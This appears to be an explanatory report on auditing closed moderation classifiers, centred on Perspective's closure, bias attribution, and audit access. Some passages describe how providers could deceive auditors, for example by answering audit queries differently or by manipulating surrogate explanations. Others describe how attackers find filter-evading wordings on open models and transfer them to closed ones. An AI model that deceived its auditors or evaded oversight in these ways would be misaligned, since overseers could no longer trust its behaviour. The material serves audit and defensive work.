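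The protocol also needs the provider's cooperation, so it is better suited to a regulator that can require cooperation than to an outside researcher. Even then, the provider knows the full set of texts and could alter its answers to all of them. The digest proves that the stored answers didn't change during the audit, but not that they match what customers get, so the auditor still needs known-answer checks or a second source.

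Hidden selection is most useful when the provider will label many texts but reveal only a few of the answers. Moderation APIs sell answers to anyone, and labeling 2,000 comments would cost about $3 at Google's 2024 price. An auditor with ordinary access could therefore buy and use all 2,000 answers, then spend another $3 to compare them with the answers from a second customer's account.

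## Explaining errors, and what access beyond queries adds

When a service wrongly flags many harmless texts about one group, an auditor can hide individual words and resubmit the text to learn which words raise the score. But those words raise the score because of how the provider trained the model, and an auditor can rarely reconstruct that training from the API's outputs alone.

### Dividing a score among the words

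Word attribution divides a text's score among its words. The usual method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a group's winnings by each player's contribution. To compute them, the auditor replaces some of the words with a placeholder, scores the result, and repeats this for every combination of hidden and visible words.

Suppose a service gives the harmless sentence "Muslims love football" a score of 0.52, just above a threshold of 0.5. With three words, there are eight versions to score:

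| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Muslims | 0.55 |
| love | 0.06 |
| football | 0.10 |
| Muslims, love | 0.48 |
| Muslims, football | 0.58 |
| love, football | 0.07 |
| All three | 0.52 |

The auditor then imagines revealing the words one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and notes how much the score rises when "Muslims" appears. In two orders it comes first and raises the score from 0.10 to 0.55. In one it follows only "love" and raises the score from 0.06 to 0.48, and in another it follows only "football" and raises it from 0.10 to 0.58. In the other two it comes last and raises the score from 0.07 to 0.52. The average rise is 0.45, which is the word's Shapley value.

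The same calculation gives −0.05 for "love" and +0.02 for "football". The three values add up to 0.42, the difference between the scores of the full sentence and the fully masked one.

Hiding one word at a time takes fewer queries but can mislead. If a comment contains two insults, hiding either one may barely lower the score, so neither would appear to matter. Testing every combination of hidden words avoids this problem, but each extra word doubles the number of versions, and a 20-word comment has more than a million. Auditors therefore use software such as SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution to the score from fewer versions.

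### Two thousand errors read by hand

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP to texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the five services had misclassified. Even for these errors alone, this took over a million queries. They grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "women", and ranked the groups by their average contribution.

Names of social groups were prominent in the false positives. On ToxiGen, the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Of Google's top 50 words, 26 were group names. In the hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores.

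The team explained only errors, so the lists don't show whether these words affect scores differently in texts that the services classified correctly. A harmless sentence with a high score must contain something that raised it, and in a short sentence about a group, the group's name is often the only distinctive word. Running the same analysis on harmless sentences that the services didn't flag would show whether "gay" raises scores generally or only alongside certain other words.

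Two members of the team then read 2,014 of the errors, 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives, with each word coloured by its contribution. They sorted the errors into categories, including these:

| Kind of error | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of false positives** | | | | | |
| Descriptive statements | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
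| Slurs | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| Replies that oppose hate | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed language | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| **Share of false negatives** | | | | | |
| Implicit hate | 23% | 19% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| Group named indirectly | 15% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Positive words | 4% | 6% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Unusual spelling | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 2% |

Google's high share of descriptive statements fits the suspicion that topic categories such as religion inflated its scores. Unusual spellings caused few of the misses at any service.

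Smaller differences in the table mean little. The two readers coded a tenth of the texts together and another tenth separately, discussing their disagreements. On a further tenth, about 200 texts, Cohen's kappa was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives. If chance alone would produce 15 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.6 means that they chose the same category for about two thirds of the texts. They also left out texts that either of them had marked as unsure, which makes the agreement look better. Only one person read each of the remaining texts.

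The categories also depend partly on the attribution. For example, the readers classed an error as bias against a neutral mention if the group's name was the only highlighted word in an otherwise neutral sentence. The coding therefore isn't independent evidence that the highlighted words caused the errors.

### From words to causes

Suppose attribution shows that "gay" adds 0.3 to the scores of harmless comments, and that 600 of the 1,000 training comments containing the word carry a toxic label. The annotators may have labeled every comment correctly, with the high share of toxic labels arising because the provider collected the comments from threads where most mentions were abusive. Or the annotators may have misread 300 friendly comments as insults, or followed instructions that counted any swearing as toxic, even between friends.

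Each history could produce a model with the same bias, but each calls for a different repair. The provider would need to collect more harmless comments if sampling caused the bias, relabel the existing ones if annotators misread them, or rewrite the instructions if those were wrong. Attribution gives no reason to choose one repair over another.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Perspective's treatment of African-American English, calling such disparities "measurable but not explicable". Outsiders can't tell whether the disparities came from the choice of annotators, Jigsaw's instructions to them, or the texts they saw. The 2025 audit's word lists therefore can't confirm its plausible suggestion that training datasets overwhelmingly label sentences containing "gay" as hateful.

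An auditor can test such a hypothesis by training substitute models. Jigsaw published many labelled comments, so the auditor could train one model on the original labels and another on corrected ones. If the corrected model is less biased, faulty labels can cause this kind of bias. But they may not have caused the bias in Perspective, because Jigsaw could have trained it on different comments.

### Masked sentences

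Masking gives the model text unlike what it normally receives. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain the model's score for a word, the auditor replaces the word with a placeholder and compares the two scores. But the placeholder never appeared on its own in the training data, so its score depends largely on the model's design and random starting values. The explanation therefore depends on them too, although people expect it to reflect only what the model learned from data.

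In the football example, suppose the service gave the fully masked sentence 0.40 instead of 0.10, with the other seven scores unchanged. Every word's value would fall by 0.10, to 0.35 for "Muslims", −0.15 for "love" and −0.08 for "football". The auditor would then conclude that mentioning football makes a comment look less hateful, only because the score for the fully masked sentence changed.

Hartmann and colleagues used the placeholder that marks a missing word in the training of the language model BERT. A service built on another model might process it as the ordinary word "mask" in brackets. Hase and colleagues propose including masked texts in the training data, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. An outside auditor can't retrain a closed service, but can repeat the analysis with the words deleted, and again with ordinary words in their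 place, and trust only results that hold each time.

### Surrogate models

A simple surrogate model, such as a decision tree, gives the auditor rules to read. However, these rules describe the surrogate, which may imitate the service badly for the group that matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts concern disabled people, and the surrogate disagrees with the service on 30 texts, all of them among those 50. The surrogate then matches the service on 97 per cent of all texts but only 40 per cent of those about disabled people.

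*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the accuracy of such imitations differed significantly between groups in data on finance, health care, college admissions and criminal justice. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai and Upadhyay, 2021) points out that an explanation can hide a model's unfairness even when nobody intends it to.

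A dishonest company could do this on purpose. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes how a company could search for surrogates at most half as unfair as the original model, then present the one that agrees most closely with the original. An auditor who builds the surrogate can also be misled. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, studied a system that never gives one group a positive decision. They expected a decision tree trained on the system's answers to reveal this through a question about group membership near the top, but showed that the operator can push that question as far down the tree as it likes.

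In a side test for *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann and colleagues lightly fine-tuned a surrogate to copy a hate speech classifier. The surrogate needed roughly 500 to 750 queries before its gap between groups matched the classifier's. *XAudit* (2022) reports that an auditor would need far fewer queries on average if the provider returned explanations with its answers, though this helps only if the explanations are honest.

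Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, show that a capable auditor can do well without any of this help. They trained models on data from a stroke trial, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as underestimating the risk for one kind of patient, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit them blind. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. When they also gave it the parameters of two neural networks, its surrogates barely improved, reproducing 95.1 per cent of the variation in the models' output, compared with 94.7 per cent from queries alone.

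GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, but 15 per cent of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check described something that wasn't in the audited model. An auditor who uses a language model to search for problems therefore has to test each finding with new queries. The audited models had 25 clinical inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and a comment can vary in far more ways.

### Whether queries are enough

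Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built, tested and deployed the system. They wrote about AI systems in general, and not all of their arguments apply equally well to moderation APIs.

Their most general argument is that queries can prove a failure exists but can't rule one out. If an auditor sends 3,000 random comments and finds no failure, the failure rate for such comments is probably below 0.1 per cent. That may satisfy a newspaper worried about ordinary readers, but someone trying to get a threat past the filter needs only one wording that works.

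Gradients make such wordings easier to find. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word comment has about 600,000 one-word substitutions, and testing them all at one query a second would take about a week. An auditor with gradients can estimate the effect of every substitution at once and query only the most promising. Outsiders can partly make up for lacking gradients by running the search on an open-weight model and trying the results on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way.

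They also argue that queries don't let an auditor test a system's parts separately. This applies to moderation, since a word list in front of a classifier can produce errors that look like the classifier's own. Fine-tuning access matters less, because auditors of chatbots use it to look for dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden, and a moderation classifier only returns scores.

A model's internal calculations can also give evidence that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If an auditor can't tell from the internal calculations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. This test would rarely show that a hate speech classifier is unbiased, because the classifier has to recognise which group a text is about to protect that group.

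To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run tests on the company's own computers, work at its offices or sign confidentiality agreements. They concede that deeper access alone doesn't make an audit rigorous, because auditors may lack money, leave out important questions or depend on the goodwill of the company that hired them.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least query access. Queries let auditors measure the finished model's errors. Reading the training data can't replace this, because the same data can produce many models with different error rates, depending on the settings and the random starting point. Auditors can also run the same queries on competing services and repeat them after every update, and the answers reveal little about the provider's technology.

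A provider that recognises an audit can answer its queries differently, so Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results of query audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. They accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. An auditor who had seen the weights early could have asked the company to justify them.

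Query access also lets auditors be more independent and cover more services. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few evaluators working inside companies, who see a lot, with a larger number of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. Hartmann and colleagues could compare five competing services because they needed only accounts. An evaluator inside one company could explain that company's errors better but couldn't tell whether its competitors do worse.

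### Measuring the value of access

Goyal and colleagues tested how much deeper access helps by simulating auditors with different resources. Each auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained on examples. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's yes-or-no predictions. The next level added the raw score. Further levels added the model's three hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe.

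In the first task, the probes estimated demographic parity gaps. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, one for group membership and four other numbers. To create a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. The probes learned from 1,155 classifiers with known gaps, and the team tested them on 253 others. The table shows how much each resource reduced the average error, where 0.01 is one percentage point of the gap:

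| Resource | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Deeper access to the model | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| More queries, from 4 up to 100 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |

The figure for queries applies to probes with at least 10,000 parameters, since very small ones couldn't use the extra data. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. A real auditor can calculate the gap without a probe. Real audits also use thousands of queries instead of 100, so internal access would probably add even less to the estimate.

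In the second task, the probes had to classify each answer from another 1,500 small classifiers, also with five inputs, as honest or manipulated. A simulated developer sometimes replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different input, choosing the most similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence.

With predictions alone, the probes' AUC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the one nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With full access, the AUC was about 0.69, so the probes still often misclassified manipulated answers as honest. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier helped little, and larger probes rarely helped.

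An outside auditor has more information than the weakest probes had. Most moderation APIs return scores, which correspond to the second level of access. The probes also used each answer by itself, whereas a real auditor can compare it with what another customer received for the same text. The chance-level result therefore applies to single yes-or-no answers without a comparison, not to query access in general.

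The sizes of these effects may differ in real services. A classifier with five numerical inputs is far simpler than one that classifies comments in dozens of languages, and the published comparisons use the best of 64 runs at each setting, which overstates the accuracy of a typical probe. The difference between the tasks is more likely to hold there, because it follows from where the relevant information is.

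### Which access answers which question

Reading the training data can reveal a likely cause of a bias, but confirming that cause requires an experiment. Someone has to change one thing, such as the labels on comments about gay people, retrain the model several times from different random starting points, and compare the error rates with those of models trained on the original data. The experiment needs the training data, the code and plenty of computing power, so the provider would usually have to run or host it.

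Other questions, such as how many people lost legitimate comments, depend on the deployer as well as the classifier. The table gives the least access that can normally answer each question:

| Question | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the service wrongly flag one group's texts more often? | Queries that return verdicts, and reliably labelled texts |
| Which words raise a text's score? | Queries that return scores |
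| Have the answers changed since the last audit? | Repeated queries and the stored earlier answers |
| Do auditors get the same answers as customers? | Queries from a second customer's account, or a customer's logs |
| Did a word list or the classifier flag a text? | A description of the system and the output of each part |
| Which internal features does the model rely on? | The model's parameters and internal calculations |
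| Did the provider train on the test texts? | The training data |
| Do the training texts link a group's name with abuse? | The training data with its labels |
| Did annotators follow their instructions? | The annotation guide, the texts and each annotator's labels |
| Did the labels cause the bias? | The training data and code, and the means to retrain the model |
| How many legitimate comments did a platform remove? | The platform's logs of comments and decisions, and new labels for a sample |
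| Did the provider know about a problem before release? | Internal test results and correspondence |

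## Deciding whether to depend on a closed moderation service

A deployer that relies on a closed moderation service can measure the service's errors but usually can't explain or fix them. It also can't keep the service running if the provider decides to end it. For example, Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, and everyone still using it will have to replace it or do without.

### Perspective from launch to closure

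Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, the same year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Publishers at the time needed to check far more comments than their moderators could read. In their 2026 history of the service, Hartmann and colleagues give several reasons for its success. It was free, it answered in about 100 milliseconds, and Jigsaw raised users' quotas on request. Jigsaw also published more documentation than most commercial providers. Perspective's association with Google and with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia and a partner in the early research, gave it credibility before anyone had validated it.

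In February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, and shared results from its customers. The New York Times had opened about a third more articles to comments. The Portuguese publisher Cofina had cut its human moderation by 60 per cent, saving at least two hours a day. In a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40 per cent of users changed a comment after a warning. The gaming platform FACEIT reported 20 per cent fewer toxic messages, but Jigsaw doesn't explain how FACEIT counted them. If FACEIT used Perspective's own scores, part of the drop may have come from players learning which insults Perspective missed.

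AI developers adopted Perspective too. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies using it to evaluate their models and clean their training data, in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. Perspective supported six languages in 2021 and eventually 18.

Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It stopped taking requests for access and larger quotas after February 2026, and it offers no help with migration. By early December there was no public sign of a postponement or of a plan to release the model. Hartmann and colleagues had asked for the model versions, the annotators' instructions and the remaining score distributions, and suggested that Jigsaw fund a successor or hand the project to another group. At the default limit of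 one query a second, a researcher who started in the first week of December could score a little over two million texts before the closure.

Some smaller sites have already moved away from Perspective. The forum software Discourse has a Perspective plugin that warns users before they post and flags toxic posts for moderators. On the plugin's support page, a user asked whether general language models could take over after the closure, and was told they could, through a Discourse feature that lets site owners write their own instructions for a language model. Another user had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate for their community, and a reply recommended a newer version.

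### What researchers lose

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research that used or studied Perspective and ended up with 241 papers. Of these, 140 used it to evaluate language models, measure online discussion or filter training text, 83 tested it as a classifier, and 18 were critiques. One researcher sorted the papers by hand, and a language model that repeated the work agreed on 80 per cent of the categories, so the boundaries between them are approximate. Still, well over half the papers used Perspective as a measuring instrument, so its errors became part of their findings.

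For many of those findings, researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, often without saying that these differ from toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score against human labels for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and released the results. Perspective scored 5.9 million of the archive's roughly 6.2 million records, and most of the failures were in languages it doesn't support. Civil Comments makes up nearly a third of the records. The archive also includes HateCheck, *HateDay* and the texts from *Lost in Moderation*.

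The archive gives later classifiers a fixed baseline, but it can't recover the scores from earlier versions of Perspective that a researcher would need to check a result from 2020. It contains record numbers and scores without the texts, so an entry loses most of its value once the original post disappears. The archive also can't be used directly to score new comments. A researcher could train a surrogate on the archived scores, but the surrogate would reproduce Perspective's faults and add some of its own.

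### One classifier as filter, labeller and judge

Dependence on one classifier is most harmful when AI developers use it at several stages, because later stages then fail to reveal its mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless sentences about gay people and 5 per cent of other harmless sentences, developers who use it again to check their results will not detect the disparity.

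1. **Filtering.** A developer removes flagged text from the training data. Of 10,000 harmless sentences about gay people, 3,000 disappear, and the language model has less ordinary text from which to learn about the subject.
2. **Labelling.** Researchers use the classifier's verdicts as labels to train other classifiers, or to train methods that steer a language model away from toxic text. These models learn that sentences about gay people are often toxic.
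3. **Grading.** The developer runs the same classifier on the output of two finished models, each of which has written 1,000 harmless answers. Model A mentions gay people in 200 of them, and the classifier flags 60 of those and 40 of the rest, a toxicity rate of 10 per cent. Model B never mentions gay people and gets 5 per cent.

The developer would conclude that Model B is half as toxic, although neither model wrote anything toxic. The loop also hides hate that the classifier misses. That hate stays in the training data, and if the finished model repeats it, the classifier will probably miss it again.

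Each of these steps has happened with Perspective. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with it, researchers have trained models on its labels, and RealToxicityPrompts and HELM used it for grading. Vasserman warned in 2023 that removing too much text about identities could leave a model unable to generate text about them. But Hartmann and colleagues built their argument from separate studies and didn't measure the whole loop in one model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

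Grading a model's output with a different classifier helps only if that classifier makes different mistakes from the one that filtered the training data. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, would be a poor choice for checking a model whose developer filtered the data with Perspective, because Detoxify's developers trained it on labeled comments released by Jigsaw, which makes Perspective. A better check is to have people label a random sample of the text that the filter removed and another of the finished model's output.

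### Moving to another provider

A deployer that replaces Perspective with another service also replaces its definition of harmful speech. Fasching and Lelkes show how much these definitions differ by comparing seven systems on the same 958,500 hateful template sentences. The average score was 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service, 0.514 for Perspective, and between 0.58 and 0.71 for OpenAI's service, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2.

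Each provider chooses its own cut-off, so different scores don't always mean different verdicts, and the same score can lead to different ones. Mistral's service flags texts that score above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that scored 0.5 at both. If a deployer carried over its threshold of 0.7 from Perspective, that number would have no particular meaning at the new service.

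Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that ranged from mild disparagement to calls for violence, about groups ranging from Asians to white nationalists. A good classifier should give these sentences different scores. OpenAI's scores varied most, with the middle half spanning 0.747, compared with 0.014 at Mistral. Fasching and Lelkes describe OpenAI's decisions as less consistent for this reason, but Mistral's narrow range suggests that it barely distinguished between the sentences.

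Other differences come from policy. For positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's average score was above 0.99 and OpenAI's was 0.03. Mistral's result suits a platform that bans praise for hate groups, while OpenAI's suits one that bans only attacks on people. Fasching and Lelkes had no human labels for the sentences, so their study can't show which service is more accurate. They are now comparing the results with people's judgments, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

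In the same article, Lelkes calls technology companies the "de facto arbiters of what speech is permissible" and objects that they have no consistent standard. Some variety is desirable, though, because a children's game and a political forum need different rules. If every site used the same classifier, a person whose harmless comments it misclassified would also have nowhere else to go. Variety is a problem when a site's rules change because it switched suppliers, without anyone there deciding to change them. Chance and Chang make a similar point about reclaimed slurs, whose treatment depends largely on "which vendor a platform happens to have integrated".

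A new service can flag as many comments as the old one without flagging the same ones. Suppose each flags 500 of 10,000 comments, but only 300 of these are the same. The moderators' workload stays constant, but 200 comments are no longer flagged and 200 others now are. The changes can also favour particular groups. Perspective's average score for hateful sentences was 0.08 higher when they were about Christians than when they were about "woke people", and OpenAI's was 0.40 higher. A new threshold would apply to both groups, so it couldn't restore the earlier balance between them.

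Before switching, a deployer can run its current service and the new one on the same recent comments for a week or two. Moderators can then read a sample of the disagreements without knowing which service flagged each comment. The results would show which service better matches the site's rules, and whether the comments the new service flags concern particular groups.

### Why deployers still choose closed services

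Price is an obvious reason. If Perspective's 500 million daily requests averaged 280 characters, the same volume would have cost about $140,000 a day at Amazon's 2024 list price and $700,000 at Google's. Large customers would negotiate discounts, but few newspapers could have paid even a small share of this.

Maintenance is harder to price. Someone has to collect new slurs, label examples in every language, retrain the model and keep it running at night. Some moderation operations are too small for this. If two hours were 60 per cent of Cofina's daily moderation work, the whole job took a little over three hours a day, and a company of that size can't employ an engineer to look after a classifier.

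A provider that serves many sites can also learn from all of them, so its next version may detect an abusive phrase from one forum before the phrase reaches another. Perspective, a free closed service, performed badly on the random tweets in *HateDay* but still beat the open academic models, as Hartmann and colleagues point out.

Secrecy also gives some protection. Anyone can download an open-weight classifier and privately try thousands of spellings of a threat against it. The same search against a closed service leaves a record and uses up a quota, and the provider can suspend the account. The protection is only partial, because an attacker can search on an open model and then try the best results on the closed one. A site that runs an open-weight model can still keep its written policy, threshold and any further training secret.

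These advantages are strongest for a small site that uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first. A mistake then causes someone a short delay, and the site could change suppliers in a few days. The advantages are much weaker for a researcher who needs to repeat a measurement in five years, or for an AI developer whose filter permanently changes what a model learns.

### The alternatives compared

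At the prices given earlier, a forum that receives 100,000 comments a day, averaging 280 characters, would pay about $28 a day to screen them with Amazon, $75 with Microsoft and $140 with Google. OpenAI's endpoint is free, but the forum would need more than the lowest tier's 5,000 requests a day. Human moderators spending 20 seconds on each comment would need about 556 hours a day, so reviewing everything by hand is realistic only for small sites.

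Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so their verdicts aren't perfect. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, using posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderators' decisions. Two of the researchers applied Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness to 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled as rude and 786 random posts that had no label. Each researcher agreed with the other, and with Bluesky's moderators, on between 83 and 92 per cent of the posts.

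They gave the same definition to seven general language models, four closed and three open-weight. The models agreed with Bluesky's decisions on 84 to 91 per cent of the posts, about as often as the people did. They also tested the models on Bluesky's labels for intolerance and threats. The table combines the three tests and leaves out posts on which the human labels conflicted:

| | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts passed |
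|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 81–97% | 91–100% |
| Four closed models | 72–98% | 93–99% |

The open-weight models could run on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Chou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the open model Llama 2 was only 63 per cent accurate at detecting toxic comments, so open models have improved a great deal. Running one locally also means users' posts never leave the platform.

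The test was easier than real moderation because it omitted disputed posts and chose its harmless examples at random. The models still wrongly flagged 4 to 9 per cent of the harmless posts as rude. On the forum with 100,000 comments, that would mean roughly 4,000 to 9,000 false flags a day, or 22 to 50 hours of checking. The models missed very little rudeness, but they missed more intolerance and threats, which they rarely overflagged. The abstract mistakenly reverses this pattern. Chou and colleagues also excluded posts on which an open-weight model was still reasoning after 10,000 tokens, and a live site would need a rule for such cases.

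Microsoft and Google run content filters in front of the closed language models they host, and these filters sometimes blocked the abusive post before the model could classify it. Chou and colleagues counted a blocked post as flagged. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, conclude that differences between language models in detecting hate speech reflect censorship as deployed more than safety training alone. A platform should therefore test a model through the service it plans to use, since another host may add different filters.

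Another weakness of hosted language models is that the provider can replace the version a customer chose. According to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, at the new model's price. Chou and colleagues tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a forum that adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro because of their results would now be using a model the researchers never tested.

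Guard models are language models that developers have trained further to judge whether text is safe. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard have open weights, so a deployer can keep a copy indefinitely. Guard models have a mixed record. Llama Guard wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless short texts in the study by Proebsting and colleagues, and the open systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested were usually worse than native speakers. Chance and Chang found that neither guard models nor general models were consistently better on reclaimed slurs, though the study's unreliable labels weaken that comparison.

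Guard models are also supposed to let deployers change the rules by editing a written policy. Hartmann and colleagues count this as an advantage of both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but Chance and Chang treat Llama Guard as impossible to steer because its output format is fixed. Edits can also have side effects. For example, permitting reclaimed slurs made ShieldGemma more lenient towards derogatory posts too. A deployer should therefore rerun its test set after every policy edit.

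Older open classifiers such as Detoxify are cheap to run but have fixed rules. Detoxify covers seven languages, and its developers warn that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone and is biased against vulnerable minorities. Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so a rival with fewer known faults may only have had less scrutiny.

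| Option | Cost for the forum | Can the deployer keep one version? | Who sets the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another closed endpoint | Free to about $140 a day | At OpenAI, until it retires the snapshot; not at Microsoft | The provider |
| Open-weight classifier | A server and some engineering | Yes | Whoever wrote the annotators' instructions |
| Open-weight guard model | A graphics card or more, and engineering | Yes, if it also saves the policy and settings | The developer, partly editable by the deployer |
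| Hosted general language model | A fee that grows with the length of the policy, the comment and the answer | Until the provider retires it | The deployer, subject to the provider's filters |
| Local general language model | One or more graphics cards, and engineering | Yes, if it also saves the policy and settings | The deployer, as far as the model follows the policy |
| Human review of everything | About 556 hours of work a day | No, since staff and habits change | The deployer |

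Most platforms will combine these options. The example forum could sensibly use a pinned closed endpoint or a local open-weight model to sort comments, and have people decide doubtful cases and appeals. AI developers and researchers have more reason to start with an open-weight model, because they need to rerun the same classifier later.

### Ten requirements for a shared replacement

An open-weight model solves the problem of access but not the problem of upkeep. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools, and they derive ten requirements from Perspective's failures:

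| Requirement | What the maintainers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a permanent version that researchers can cite, and record the model, dataset and metric behind each result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures, under which conditions, and where it stops being reliable |
| Contextuality | Accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and report when it is missing |
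| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree about the text |
| Multilinguality | Test and publish the performance for each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and free of any one company, and never let it grade models trained on its own labels |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and annotation rules to outside audit, including details about the annotators |
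| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with the communities affected, and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Have independent auditors test the tool continuously, and publish their findings and the repairs |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service by leaving |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no existing classifier meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirement. They fault OpenAI's endpoint because the model behind its alias can change. This is a little harsh, since the dated snapshot gives repeatable results while OpenAI keeps it available. A guard model can be just as repeatable if its users save the weights, policy and settings. Validity is harder to establish because someone has to show that the scores measure the intended kind of harm in each setting.

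Some of the institutions already exist. EleutherAI, a research group, maintains widely used software for testing language models, and contributors raise a test's version number whenever a change affects its results. MLCommons, a non-profit whose AI safety group includes companies, universities and civil society, maintains a versioned safety benchmark called AILuminate. MLCommons also took over Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that started at Meta, in 2022, and Perspective could have moved to a new owner in the same way.

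Some of the requirements conflict with other aims. A tool that considers who is speaking has to collect personal data about authors and the people they discuss, and details about annotators could compromise their privacy too. Publishing the model and its training examples helps outside auditors, but also people who want to evade the filter. The maintainers could release the full data for a retired version and keep the newest examples private for a few months, but auditors would have to wait for them.

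Money is probably the largest obstacle. Research grants usually end long before people stop using a classifier. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but they ask three scholarly associations (for computational linguistics, computing and communication research) to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. Such a group could plausibly maintain a downloadable model with documented versions. Answering hundreds of millions of requests a day for publishers would be a much larger job, so platforms would probably have to run the model themselves or pay a company to host it.

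### A checklist for deployers

Before choosing a service:

- Write down what the site prohibits, with examples of borderline comments on both sides, before reading any provider's categories.
- Collect recent comments from the site, have moderators label them without seeing any scores, and measure the FPR and FNR for each important group and language. Include an open-weight model in the test.
- Choose a threshold for each service separately, and decide which scores lead to human review and which, if any, lead to automatic removal.
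- Ask whether the provider offers a fixed version, how long it will keep it, and how much notice it gives before a change or closure. Put the answers in the contract if the provider will agree.
- Check what the provider may do with users' comments, and whether the contract allows the deployer to share stored scores with an outside auditor.

While using it:

- Save each score with the date, model version and threshold, for as long as privacy rules allow.
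- Send a fixed set of test comments every week, and compare the verdicts with the stored ones.
- Give people a way to appeal to a human, and count how often appeals succeed for each kind of comment.
- Have moderators read a random sample of comments that the service passed, since nobody appeals against missed abuse.
- Decide in advance whether the site will publish or hold comments when the service doesn't respond.
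- When filtering training data for a language model, keep a sample of the removed text for people to check, and don't rely on the same classifier to grade the result.

Before leaving it:

- Keep a second service or a local model tested and ready, with the connection to the provider in one replaceable part of the software.
- Run the old and new services side by side, and have moderators read the disagreements.
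- Rescore any text needed for later comparisons while the old service still works.
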